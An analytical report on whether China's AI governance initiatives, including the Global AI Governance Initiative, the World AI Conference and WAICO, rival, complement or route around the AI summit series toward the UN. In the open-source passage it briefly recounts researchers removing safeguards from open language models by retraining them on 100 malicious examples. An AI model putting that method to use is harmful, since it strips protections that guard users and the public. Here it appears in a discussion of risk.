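# China's AI governance forums and the AI summit series: rivals, complements or a route to the United Nations

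## What are the AI summits, and what would make another forum their rival?

The AI summits are a series of international meetings at which governments, technology companies and researchers discuss how to govern artificial intelligence. The first took place at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, followed by Seoul in 2024, Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026. Geneva will host the next in June 2027. Over the same years China has issued its own statement of principles and action plan, started a yearly diplomatic meeting in Shanghai and, in July 2026, launched an intergovernmental organisation. Observers disagree about whether these efforts compete with the summits, do work the summits leave undone, or move AI governance toward the United Nations, and the answer depends a good deal on what kind of forum the summits are.

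### How a summit works

The AI summit series began when Britain convened the Bletchley meeting to work out next steps for the safe development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). It continued because other governments offered to hold further summits. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) points out that this is unusual. States normally start by signing a treaty that creates an organisation, and its secretariat (permanent staff) then calls meetings. The yearly UN climate conferences came about this way. The AI summits began without a treaty and still have no secretariat.

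The choice of the next host shows how loose the arrangement is. According to the Swiss government's *AI Summit 2027* (2026), Switzerland worked on the plans with India before saying in January 2026 that it was willing to organise the 2027 summit. It left the final decision to the New Delhi meeting, where the Swiss president announced three weeks later that the summit would be held in Geneva. Velasco and colleagues call the selection of hosts ad hoc and recommend that countries bid two years ahead and vote.

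Once chosen, the host government sets the agenda itself. According to the Swiss government's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), the cabinet chose the theme for Geneva, "Bridging Innovation and Trust", on 12 August 2026. It also named two priorities and put Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, in charge of carrying them out. The main event will cost an estimated six million francs.

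The host also decides who comes. The first day at Bletchley brought together 28 countries, including Britain and China, and the European Union. On the second day, a smaller group of ten countries and the EU met with executives from AI companies. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the United States and its allies and partners in this group, but not China. Seoul kept both formats. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a proposal for new international institutions, describes the result as twin tracks, a large one with China and a small one of US allies. The Paris summit that followed was open to many more countries, with more than 90 expected.

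*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, describes a shift from ad hoc gatherings to a more structured and recurring process. The summits do now recur, but the shift is harder to see in other respects, since each host still sets the agenda from scratch and chooses its own guests.

### What a declaration binds anyone to

The summit declarations commit countries to nothing in law. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the countries resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks, and each government judges for itself what is appropriate. The New Delhi text is looser still. The version reproduced by the Embassy of India, Belgrade, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), uses the word "voluntary" ten times, and the endorsers only "take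 note" of most of the summit's products.

Governments can also sign late. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) counted 88 endorsements on 21 February and 91 three days later. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) lists both the United States and China among the 88. Signing requires so little that a signature is weak evidence of commitment to the series, and the absence of one may be more informative.

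The summits have still had effects, mostly through companies and institutes. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) recounts that at Seoul, large developers including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the Chinese start-up Zhipu AI, promised to write and apply safety frameworks for their frontier systems. Velasco and colleagues credit the first two summits with those promises, an international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI, and national AI safety institutes in Britain, the United States and elsewhere. Their memo's thirty authors include the official who led Britain's preparations for Bletchley and the scientist who chaired the report, so its praise comes partly from people assessing their own work. But the promises, report and institutes do exist, and they give a rival forum something definite to compete with.

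### From safety to action to impact

The official names of the summits show how their focus changed: the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley, the AI Action Summit in Paris and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. The Bletchley declaration warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, and names cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern. The Seoul summit put innovation and inclusivity alongside safety, and Paris added work streams on topics such as the future of employment and culture. The New Delhi declaration has seven pillars, including skills, science, energy efficiency and the "democratizing" of AI resources. One pillar concerns trustworthy AI, but the words "safety", "risk" and "frontier" do not appear in the text.

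Hosts' priorities explain much of this. Before the Paris summit, Velasco and colleagues observed that each meeting had largely followed its host's national interests. They urged the series to keep advanced AI as its core, because no other forum dealt specifically with the most capable systems. The next two hosts did not take the advice. The Swiss have set two priorities for Geneva, prosperity for all and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI, so safety returns as part of the second.

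The summits' focus has shifted, so any comparison with China's forums depends on which summit is used. A forum about access to AI and development would have had little in common with the Bletchley summit in 2023, but it would share much of the New Delhi summit's agenda in 2026.

### China's four forums and the UN track

The Global AI Governance Initiative ("the Initiative") is a short statement of principles that Xi Jinping, China's leader, announced on 18 October 2023, two weeks before Bletchley. The World AI Conference (WAIC) is a yearly conference and trade fair held in Shanghai since 2018. China has added a High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance to it. The Global AI Governance Action Plan ("the 2025 Action Plan") is a thirteen-point document that Premier Li Qiang presented at WAIC in July 2025. The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is an intergovernmental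 body based in Shanghai. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement.

"Forum" is a loose word for these. Two of the four are texts, and a text has no members and holds no meetings.

| Date | Summit series | China's forums | United Nations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 October 2023 | | Xi announces the Initiative | |
| 1–2 November 2023 | Bletchley Park | | |
| 21–22 May 2024 | Seoul (with Britain as co-host) | | |
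| September 2024 | | | Global Digital Compact |
| 10–11 February 2025 | Paris | | |
| 26 July 2025 | | 2025 Action Plan and proposal for WAICO, at WAIC | |
| February 2026 | New Delhi | | |
| July 2026 | | 29 countries sign WAICO's founding agreement (16 July); Xi addresses WAIC (17–20 July) | First Global Dialogue on AI Governance, Geneva |
| 21–22 June 2027 | Geneva | | |

The right-hand column shows the UN track, the General Assembly's own work on AI. In September 2024 the member states agreed the Global Digital Compact, a general plan for cooperation on digital technology. The track now has two bodies for AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance is where governments and others meet. The first Dialogue drew several thousand people from more than 170 countries to Geneva, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de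 l'IA à Genève* (2026). The number of countries was nearly twice the number of New Delhi's endorsers. The Swiss minister Albert Rösti announced the dates of the next AI summit in his speech there, so there is at least some contact between the two processes.

### When one institution challenges another

In *Contested multilateralism*, Morse and Keohane (2014) set three conditions for a challenge to an existing institution. The institution must have a mission, rules and settled practices; a coalition dissatisfied with it must move its activity to another institution, old or new; and the second institution's rules or practices must conflict with those of the first or significantly modify them. Morse and Keohane call the move regime shifting if the coalition turns to an existing institution that suits it better, and competitive regime creation if it founds a new one.

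Their example of the latter is the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA). The existing International Energy Agency (IEA) dated from the oil shock of the 1970s and concentrated on fossil fuels. Germany, supported mainly by Denmark and Spain, concluded that the IEA would never lead on renewable energy and organised the founding of IRENA. The United States and the IEA's secretariat resisted, but seventy-five states signed in January 2009. Four years later IRENA had well over a hundred signatories, including the United States and all but two of the IEA's other members, and the IEA had become more supportive of renewables.

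Morse and Keohane use patents and copyright as an example of regime shifting. In the 1980s rich countries wanted stronger protection, but developing countries blocked them in the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), where each country has one vote. The rich countries then took the matter to the world trade talks, where they could make market access depend on stronger protection, and got their agreement in 1994.

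This scheme fits the AI summits imperfectly. The summits have, or had, a mission, and they have practices: the host invites participants, companies take part, and a declaration follows. But they have almost no rules for a challenger to break. Morse and Keohane expect a challenge when a coalition cannot change an institution from inside and has an alternative outside it. The summits have no charter to amend and hold no votes, but a government that dislikes one can lobby the host, wait for another host, or offer to host. The theory would fit neatly only if a government found all these options closed or too slow.

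Morse and Keohane also do not count a new body as a challenger if an existing institution created it. An AI organisation created by the General Assembly would therefore not be a rival to the UN, whatever its effect on the summits.

#### What a forum was built for, and what it does

A new forum can turn out to be more or less of a rival than its founders intended. When governments opened the trade talks that took over intellectual property, they declared the work to be "without prejudice to other complementary initiatives", including WIPO's, but WIPO then struggled for years to stay relevant. IRENA's founders meant it as a challenge to an older agency, yet by 2013 Morse and Keohane saw signs of a rapprochement between the two. *Contested multilateralism as credible signaling* offers a possible explanation. Founding a second institution is costly, so it convinces the other side that the dissatisfied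 states are serious. The two sides may then reach a compromise and cooperate more than before.

A founding text that promises to complement existing forums therefore proves little about effect, and a hostile purpose does not settle the matter either.

### Three readings of the Chinese forums

On one reading, China's forums and the AI summits are rivals. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, in DigiChina's *Forum* on the July 2026 conference, sees WAICO as a bid to compete with the United States over global AI governance and "a deliberate counterweight to Western-led bodies". She names the Global Partnership on AI, which France and Canada launched and the OECD now houses, but does not mention the summits. She will not believe that WAICO has real traction until a broader range of countries signs on.

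The summits and China's forums can also be read as complements. If the summits exist to deal with the most capable systems, as Velasco and colleagues wanted, there is room for another body devoted to capacity building, meaning the training, infrastructure, data and technical help that let a country develop, use and govern AI. Johanna Costigan, also writing for DigiChina, thinks China's offer to keep developing countries from being shut out of the AI economy matters to countries without frontier laboratories, which is most of the world. But this reading assumes that the summits and the forums do different work, and the New Delhi summit made that division less clear.

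The remaining possibility is that the forums are a route to the United Nations. Basu (2026) notes in *China's Pivot on Global AI* that the 2025 Action Plan treats the UN as the "main channel" for governing AI. He expects China to use WAICO to build a preliminary consensus among its members and then coordinate their positions at the UN. He does not find this reassuring, because he thinks Beijing increasingly believes it can control the UN.

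Basu's version shows that "a route to the UN" is ambiguous. It may be the friendliest of the three readings for the UN, but for the summits it could amount to regime shifting, in which a powerful state moves the issue from meetings where a host chooses the guests to an assembly where every state has a vote, and uses the assembly to reduce the meetings' authority. So even if the forums were found to lead to the UN, they might also compete with the summits.

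### Five tests

The readings predict different things, and five questions can separate them.

| Test | Favours "rival" | Favours "complement" | Favours "route to the UN" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Membership:** who may join, and who does? | Entry for like-minded states only, or members who stay away from the summits | Open entry, with many states active in both | Entry for every UN member, with members who act together at the UN |
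| **Function:** is it the same job? | The forum does what the summits do | It does what the summits leave undone | It prepares UN decisions or carries them out |
| **Rules:** do they conflict? | A state cannot follow both | A state can follow both without strain | The rules repeat or apply UN texts |
| **Links:** is one forum tied to the other? | No tie to the summits, or a claim to replace them | Joint work or coordinated schedules with the summits | Reporting duties to the UN, or a formal role for it |
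| **Conduct:** does the sponsor stay active in the older forum? | China withdraws from the summits as its own forums grow | China takes part as before | China's main effort goes into UN bodies |

Shared membership is the easiest measure to count, but it is also easy to misread. The New Delhi declaration has some 90 endorsers and will overlap with almost any list of states, so the 28 countries at Bletchley make a sharper comparison. Even a large overlap would not rule out rivalry, since nearly all IEA members eventually joined its challenger. A small overlap could mean that a forum is a hostile bloc or that it serves countries the early summits never invited, and its terms of entry help to show which.

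Whether a Chinese forum rivals the summits in function depends on which summit it is compared with. A rival to Bletchley would work on frontier risk (safety promises from companies, shared science and testing), while a rival to New Delhi would work on skills, access and infrastructure. The same forum could look like a complement to one summit and a competitor to the other.

Voluntary texts can hardly contradict each other in law, so the rules test has to compare principles and practices, such as whether companies and civil society take part or only states do. The two sides' texts no longer differ over respect for national sovereignty, a constant theme of Chinese diplomacy, because the New Delhi declaration also contains a pledge to respect it.

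A forum's links to the UN vary in strength. Praising the UN in a preamble takes one line, while a duty to report to the General Assembly requires work every year. The summits are a useful benchmark, and their own texts show little connection to the UN. The Bletchley declaration refers four times to "existing international fora" but mentions the United Nations only once, in the name of the Sustainable Development Goals, and the New Delhi text doesn't mention it at all.

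China's conduct is the most direct evidence of a forum's effect, whereas entry terms, rules and formal links mainly show what the founders intended, or wanted others to think they intended. But the host controls the invitations, so China's absence from a session may be the host's decision, as on the second day at Bletchley. Conduct should therefore be judged by what China did when it had a choice: whom it sent, what it signed (it declined the Seoul declaration and endorsed those of Paris and New Delhi), and whether any of that changed once it had its own forum.

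## Was the Global AI Governance Initiative an answer to Bletchley?

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before the Bletchley summit opened, and some analysts saw it as a reply. Huang, in *Beijing’s Vision of Global AI Governance*, called the timing "striking". *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites an interpretation of the Initiative as a response to Western-led efforts. If China wrote it to compete with Bletchley, its forums and the summits have been rivals from the start. But China had used much of the wording before Britain planned a summit, and the sharpest passages apply more closely to American chip controls than to anything on the Bletchley agenda.

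### What the Initiative contains

The Initiative has three introductory paragraphs and eleven points. In the English version from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), all but one of the points begin "We should", and none includes a deadline, a budget or a body to carry it out.

The fourth point is the most political. China wants every country to have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever its "size, strength, or social system". "Social system" is meant to cover one-party states such as China. China also asks countries to share AI knowledge and release AI technologies as open source. It opposes "forming exclusive groups" to hold back other countries' AI, and disrupting the AI supply chain through "technological monopolies" and "unilateral coercive measures", a common Chinese term for sanctions and export controls. The Chinese original, the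 Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *全球人工智能治理倡议*, describes both the obstruction and the disruption as malicious, a word the English translation omits.

On sovereignty, the Initiative says that anyone who supplies AI to another country should obey that country's laws. Only the Chinese version adds that suppliers should accept that country's jurisdiction. China also opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in other countries' internal affairs.

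On safety, China proposed testing and assessing AI according to its level of risk, and managing it more or less strictly depending on that level. It also said developers should ensure that AI "always remains under human control". It did not specify who would do the testing or what the risk levels would be.

In the Initiative's last point, China calls for more aid to developing countries and a greater voice for them, and supports "discussions within the United Nations framework to establish an international institution to govern AI". The wording leaves open whether the institution itself would belong to the UN, which mattered more once China founded its own organisation. In its newsletter *AI Safety in China #4*, the Beijing-based safety consultancy Concordia AI called the Initiative the most comprehensive document China had yet issued on international AI governance, but found it unclear what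 sort of institution China had in mind.

### The dates

| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 August | Xi speaks about AI governance at the BRICS summit in Johannesburg |
| 24 August | Britain announces the dates and place of the Bletchley summit |
| 19 September | Britain confirms that it has invited China |
| 17 October | The Belt and Road Forum opens in Beijing; the United States tightens its chip export rules |
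| 18 October | Xi announces the Initiative at the Forum |
| 23 October | China's UN ambassador sends the text to the Secretary-General |
| 26 October | Britain says that China has accepted its invitation |
| 30 October | The G7 issues its code of conduct; the UN puts this date on document A/78/565 |
| 1 November | The Bletchley summit opens |

The launch was modest. Xi's speech to the Forum, *Building an Open, Inclusive and Interconnected World For Common Development* (2023), listed eight steps to support the Belt and Road, China's programme of infrastructure and trade links. The fifth included two sentences on AI, after a promise of more joint laboratories. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs explained the Initiative the same day in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). Neither the speech nor the remarks mentioned the British summit.

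China then took the text to the UN. *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (Zhang, 2023) asked the Secretary-General to circulate the text to the General Assembly under five agenda items, including those on cybercrime and the ban on biological weapons. The UN document, A/78/565, is dated 30 October, two days before the Bletchley summit, but the production code on its first page ends in 091123, which suggests that UN staff finished it only on 9 November. China chose the date of the letter, not the date on the document, so the document's closeness to the summit is little evidence of Chinese intentions.

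China cannot have been responding to the published Bletchley Declaration or the G7 code, because both came after the Initiative, but it could have been anticipating them. Britain announced the summit's dates on 24 August (Wingate, 2023, *Rishi Sunak announces Bletchley Park as site of autumn AI summit*), and the UK government published more about its aims on 4 September. On 19 September the government confirmed that it had invited China (Hughes, 2023, *China invited to Sunak’s AI summit despite Westminster spy row*). The Initiative's drafters therefore had at least a month to take the summit into account.

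The timing does not show why they would have done so. Publishing principles shortly before Bletchley would have suited a government that wanted to upstage the summit as well as one that expected to attend and wanted a position to bring. China was at least considering attendance. LBC's *China has accepted UK invite to AI summit, says Dowden* (2023) quotes Britain's deputy prime minister on 26 October as expecting China to come, although Chatham House's *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023) still described its attendance as uncertain that month.

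### Other explanations for the date and the wording

The Belt and Road Forum alone explains the Initiative's date. The Forum marked ten years of the Belt and Road, and by 13 September China had announced that it would take place in October (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Proposal of the People’s Republic of China on the Reform and Development*, 2023). Xi also often unveiled such documents at international conferences. Naoko Eto's *How AI fits into China’s raft of global initiatives* (Institute of Geoeconomics) places the Initiative alongside his earlier ones on development (2021), security (2022) and civilisation (March 2023). The Forum gave him an audience largely from developing countries, to whom an offer of equal rights would appeal.

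But the Forum explains only the timing of Xi's speech. China's earlier statements are a better guide to why AI was on the programme.

On 16 November 2022, two weeks before the release of ChatGPT, China submitted its *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Strengthening Ethical Governance* (2022) to a UN arms-control meeting in Geneva (Xinhua, 2022). The paper already asked governments to keep AI under human control, manage it in tiers and oppose "exclusive groups". In July 2023, Ambassador Zhang told the Security Council that the UN should have the central coordinating role. He also wanted a greater voice for developing countries, and accused "a certain developed country" of building "exclusive small clubs" (Zhang, *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI*, 2023).

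The closest match to the Initiative comes from Xi's speech at the summit of the BRICS countries (Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa). In *Remarks by H.E. Xi Jinping President of the People's Republic of China*, Xi (2023) called for governance frameworks and standards with broad consensus, to make AI "more secure, reliable, controllable and equitable". The Initiative repeats the sentence almost word for word. Xi spoke the day before Britain announced the dates of the Bletchley summit, though its plan for an autumn summit was already known. The passage begins "we reaffirm" in the Chinese text of the Initiative and "we call on all countries" in the English.

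Some of the October text does seem to have been new: the wording on equal rights regardless of a country's social system, the appeal for open source, and the explicit support for talks on an international institution. Huang adds sovereignty as a separate principle to this list. Bletchley may have prompted China to collect its scattered positions into one document and add to them, but no Chinese statement confirms this, and none of the additions concerns the frontier models that Britain wanted to discuss.

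There is stronger evidence that the Initiative was a response to US chip controls. On 17 October the United States tightened its restrictions on selling AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The next day, the state newspaper Global Times published *China launches Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), whose headline presented the Initiative as "an open approach in contrast to US blockade". The article complains that Western countries are competing to write the rules for AI, but does not mention Bletchley. Geopolitechs' *The Chinese government briefed foreign media on its "Global AI Governance Initiative"* reports that the cyberspace official Gao Lin also attacked the "malicious blockade" of the AI supply chain at a briefing in Beijing on 24 November, asking, "If we cannot develop together, how can we govern together?"

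China is very unlikely to have written the Initiative's eleven points overnight in response to the new rules. But the rules extended controls that the United States had first imposed in October 2022, about six weeks before China's ethics paper objected to "malicious obstruction of other countries’ technological development". In its governance proposal of September 2023, China complained about "small yards with high fences", a reference to American officials' description of their policy. So the chip controls as a whole explain the fourth point well, while the update of 17 October mainly gave state media a convenient contrast. *Securing the Future of GenAI* (2024) also treats the Initiative as partly an alternative to American restrictions.

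The G7, a group of rich democracies, is a plausible secondary target of the initiative. It began work on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in May, without China, and issued it on 30 October, the date given in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026). At the BRICS summit Xi had objected to countries that form exclusive groups and present "their own rules as international norms". That criticism fits the G7's work better than the Bletchley summit, to which China was invited.

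### The Initiative and the Bletchley Declaration compared

The two texts have a good deal in common, as the table shows. It uses the declaration as published by the UK government.

| Subject | The Initiative | The Bletchley Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | "People-centered" AI for the benefit of humanity | "Human-centric, trustworthy and responsible" AI |
| Privacy, bias, explainability, disinformation | Covered | Covered |
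| Human control | AI "always remains under human control" | "Appropriate human oversight"; concern about loss of control |
| Testing | A system based on risk levels | Safety testing and evaluation, especially by frontier developers |
| National differences | "Full respect" for them | Approaches "may differ based on national circumstances" |
| Developing countries | Aid, a greater voice and equal rights | Help with capacity building |
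| Misuse | By terrorists, extremists and organised crime | Intentional misuse, with special concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology |
| Rights | "Rights and interests of humanity" | "Human rights and fundamental freedoms" |
| Frontier AI and catastrophic harm | Absent | The central subject |
| Sovereignty, exclusive groups, supply chains | Covered | Absent |
| Open source | Encouraged | Absent |
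| Military AI | A "prudent and responsible attitude" | Absent |
| Next steps | UN discussions about an institution | A scientific research network and further summits |

The Initiative does not look like a rival to the Bletchley Declaration in terms of rules, because neither text forbids anything the other requires. A government could endorse both, and China accepted the Declaration two weeks after issuing the Initiative.

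The Initiative promotes open source, which conflicts somewhat with the Bletchley Declaration. The Declaration's signatories gave developers of frontier AI a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including the prevention of misuse. Misuse is harder to prevent once anyone can modify a model. Concordia AI's newsletter describes an experiment in which researchers in China and California made openly available language models produce harmful content by retraining them on 100 malicious examples, which took an hour on one graphics processor. But the Initiative does not require developers to release everything, so a government could promote open source in general and still hold back the most dangerous systems.

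The Initiative's objection to exclusive groups applies more to the summit's format than to its declaration. The declaration promises an "inclusive global dialogue", but China was not in the smaller group that met on the second day. The Initiative came out before that meeting, so the most one can say is that the format conflicted with a principle China had already stated.

The Initiative conflicts more sharply with American trade policy. The United States could sign the Bletchley Declaration and keep its chip controls because the declaration does not address them, but endorsing the Initiative would have meant disowning those controls.

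Like Bletchley, the Initiative leaves room for participants other than states. China invites companies, research institutes, civil organisations and individuals to take part, and encourages "multiple stakeholders" to help build consensus. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* is therefore mistaken in saying that the Initiative would make countries the only actors in international cooperation on AI. It also reports that China followed up the Initiative with dedicated workshops attended by around 40 states, mainly from the Global South, although China did not publish a complete list.

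### What China's delegate told the summit

Wu Zhaohui, a Chinese vice-minister of science and technology, introduced the Initiative at Bletchley's first plenary session on 1 November, according to *AI in spotlight as UK summit gets underway* (Gale and Xing, 2023), an article in the state newspaper China Daily. He asked for better management of AI's risks and a greater say for the Global South. Concordia AI reports that he also called for AI to remain under human control.

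Wu repeated the Initiative's first point with small changes. RTHK's *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023) quotes him as saying "We pursue a people-centred approach and develop AI for good", on condition of "ensuring social security" and respecting people's rights. He also offered to contribute to an "international mechanism" with broad participation, in remarks carried by NBC DFW.

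In the accounts by China Daily, Xinhua and Concordia AI, he does not complain about exclusive groups, technological monopolies or the supply-chain blockade that Gao attacked in Beijing three weeks later. According to Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit*, the Chinese delegation promoted the Initiative and called the summit "an important platform for dialogue". Courtesy to the host may explain part of this. Still, the delegation sought an audience for the Initiative at Bletchley, which is hard to reconcile with trying to draw governments away from the summit.

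China kept promoting the Initiative after the summit. Its ambassador in London, Zheng Zeguang, did so in The Times on 11 November, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Chinese Ambassador to the UK Zheng Zeguang Publishes an Article* (2023). In *Contribution by China* (2025), the Chinese government presented the Initiative to a UN commission on science and technology in Geneva.

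## How did Shanghai's World AI Conference become a diplomatic forum?

The Initiative created no meeting at which governments could discuss it. China later provided one by adding a session for ministers to the World AI Conference, a Shanghai trade fair. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Coordinator for AI Affairs of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (2026) says China built its platform for international exchange "on the basis of the World AI Conference". By July 2026 the event was important enough for Xi Jinping to open it in person. It now does much of what the New Delhi summit did, but China is its permanent host and writes its documents.

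### From trade fair to ministerial meeting

*Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* (Thome, 2026) traces the conference to the 2017 national AI plan, which aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Shanghai wanted to be a hub for the new industry, and its plan for 2019–2021 treated the conference as a way to attract innovation resources from around the world. The central government approved and co-hosted the event. In a letter to the first conference in September 2018, Xi Jinping wrote that AI would raise new questions of law, security, employment, ethics and governance, and that countries should explore them together.

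In its early years the conference drew attention mainly for its business guests. In 2019 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, debated the future of AI with Elon Musk there. American companies later became less prominent. Qu's *China's biggest AI conference kicks off this week* reported that Qualcomm was the only US sponsor in 2023. Apple, Amazon, Microsoft and Tesla still took part, but OpenAI did not.

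The conference became a diplomatic forum in 2024, when China held its first ministerial meeting there and the event took its present name, the World AI Conference and High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance. Premier Li Qiang, China's second-ranked official, also attended that year, and Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) notes that nobody of his rank had done so before. The fair remained much larger than the diplomatic part. Fortune (2024) counted 500 exhibitors and over 300,000 attendees.

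The 2024 conference also issued the Shanghai Declaration, dated 4 July. Its five aims were to promote AI development, keep AI safe, develop a system of governance, improve public participation and literacy, and raise the quality of life. Thome writes that "signatories" agreed to these aims but names none, so the Declaration is better read as the organisers' own text than as an agreement between states.

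A year later Li opened the conference by proposing an international AI cooperation organisation, and the organisers published the thirteen-point 2025 Action Plan. More than 30 other countries and international organisations joined the ministerial meeting, where Chinese vice foreign minister Ma Zhaoxu invited them to help design the new body. Concordia AI found that the meeting had no immediate output and seemed to focus on cooperation among countries of the Global South. Most of the foreign officials who heard Li's speech were also from developing countries, according to The Star's *China prepares to unseat US in fight for AI market* (2025).

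### Xi's speech in 2026

Xi had previously made his fullest remarks on AI at study sessions of the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership body, and outsiders saw only summaries. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing for DigiChina, points out that in Shanghai he addressed both the nation and the world.

China treated the opening on 17 July like a state occasion. According to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), Xi and his wife hosted a banquet for the foreign dignitaries the night before, and he posed for a group photograph with the heads of delegation. The president of Kazakhstan, the prime ministers of Cambodia and Thailand, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, also spoke at the ceremony.

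Xi urged governments to coordinate their AI strategies, rules and technical standards, and to help the Global South build capacity so that AI would not create "new historical injustice". Without naming the United States, he also objected to "overstretching the national security concept", a common Chinese complaint about American technology controls. The ministry reports that the four guest speakers "echoed the initiatives and steps" he proposed, but this is the host's summary of their speeches and does not amount to a UN endorsement.

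*Xi pitches China as leader of new global AI order* (Chen, Hall and Baptista, 2026) interprets the speech as a challenge to American influence and presents China's coalition as a rival to Pax Silica, a US-led initiative to secure supply chains for AI and critical minerals. *China narrows AI gap, challenges US influence* (Zheng, 2026) makes the same comparison. Neither article mentions the AI summits.

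### How the conference works

Five national bodies organised the 2026 conference with the Shanghai government: the ministries for foreign affairs, industry, education and science, and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), which is responsible for economic planning (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). Graham Webster, a Stanford researcher who attended in 2025, told Hendrix that people there said the government was taking a larger role than before in what had been a mostly industry-led event (Hendrix, 2025, *Unpacking China's Global AI Governance Plan*).

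The conference has no member states, so China decides whom to invite, just as the host of an AI summit does. Unlike the summits, the conference always has the same host.

The conference draws guests from many countries, but Chinese organisers run it. Some Chinese scholars nevertheless present it as multilateral. CISS's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), a podcast from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, includes a segment on the conference's evolution "from a Tech Expo to a Multilateral Platform". One guest was Yao Xu, secretary-general of the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, which was launched at the 2025 opening ceremony, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Key global AI governance initiatives unveiled at WAIC 2025* (2025).

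The trade fair, the expert forums and the government meeting run side by side. In 2026, crowds filled an exhibition hall of robots and company stands while officials and academics spoke in a building across the street. Samm Sacks of New America, who describes the scene for DigiChina, says companies study these speeches for policy guidance they may benefit from following. There were nearly 160 forums, and Yicai's *Over 300 AI Products to Make Their Global Debut at WAIC* (2026) reports that organisers also added a high-level academic conference for the first time.

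Outsiders can shape the expert programme more easily than the official one. In 2025 Concordia AI hosted a forum on AI safety and governance, and the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, helped run a workshop on the sidelines about coordination in an AI crisis. Webster, by contrast, could not get into the opening session.

The fair helps China's diplomacy because visiting officials can hear an offer of assistance and then look at Chinese products nearby. In 2025 Webster saw a whole stand on how the national weather service planned to use AI. The next year Xi offered 30 countries the use of MAZU, an AI system for weather warnings. The conference is also still a place to do business. China Daily's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026) puts intended purchases at a record 20.36 billion yuan, about $3 billion.

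### Who came, and what the hosts counted

The Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) reports that official representatives from 102 countries and international organisations attended the conference, and that representatives from about 80 attended the High-Level Meeting. Neither figure separates countries from organisations. The city also counted 1,568 experts, including 432 foreign guest speakers. China Daily reports over 400,000 on-site visitors and 1,117 companies, but does not say whether it counted people again if they came on more than one day.

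New Delhi's best-known figure is the 91 countries and organisations that endorsed a declaration. The 102 counted in Shanghai only had to send someone, so the larger number does not show wider support.

The visitor numbers are also hard to compare. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* says that "tens of thousands" attended in New Delhi, but that is a journalist's round figure for a summit, while Shanghai's total includes exhibition visitors. It is more useful to compare Shanghai's government meeting with its own past attendance, which rose from just over 30 countries and organisations in 2025 to about 80 in 2026.

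Accounts of the 2025 and 2026 conferences barely mention Western governments. Concordia AI gives only a total for the 2025 ministerial meeting, and the Shanghai government does not name the 102 delegations of 2026. Some Western countries may have sent diplomats, but probably no G7 president or prime minister attended, since the hosts would have wanted to publicize such a visit and neither China's foreign ministry nor Chen and colleagues mention one. Tanner and colleagues report that the United States sent a senior adviser from the White House science office to the UN's Global Dialogue in Geneva ten days before the 2026 conference.

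The prominent Western guests of 2025 were mostly academics and former executives. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio gave keynote speeches, and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt took part in a public conversation. Hinton and Schmidt also met Shanghai's party secretary, a member of the Politburo. Hinton, Schmidt and Musk did not attend in 2026, according to Thome.

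Other Western specialists did come that year. Paul Triolo, an American consultant on Chinese technology, spoke on a panel about international cooperation (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026, *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*). But the leading American laboratories were not prominent. *Global Business Leaders Share Views on the Future of China's AI Sector* (Peng, Ning and colleagues, 2026) collects the views of nearly 30 business leaders on the opening day. They included the head of L'Oréal China and the founder of the US biotech firm Insilico Medicine, but nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A press round-up can miss people, but this one fits the decline in American participation since 2019. Rogier Creemers of Leiden University told Zheng that the Global North's lack of trust remains China's biggest structural disadvantage.

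### Whose documents are they?

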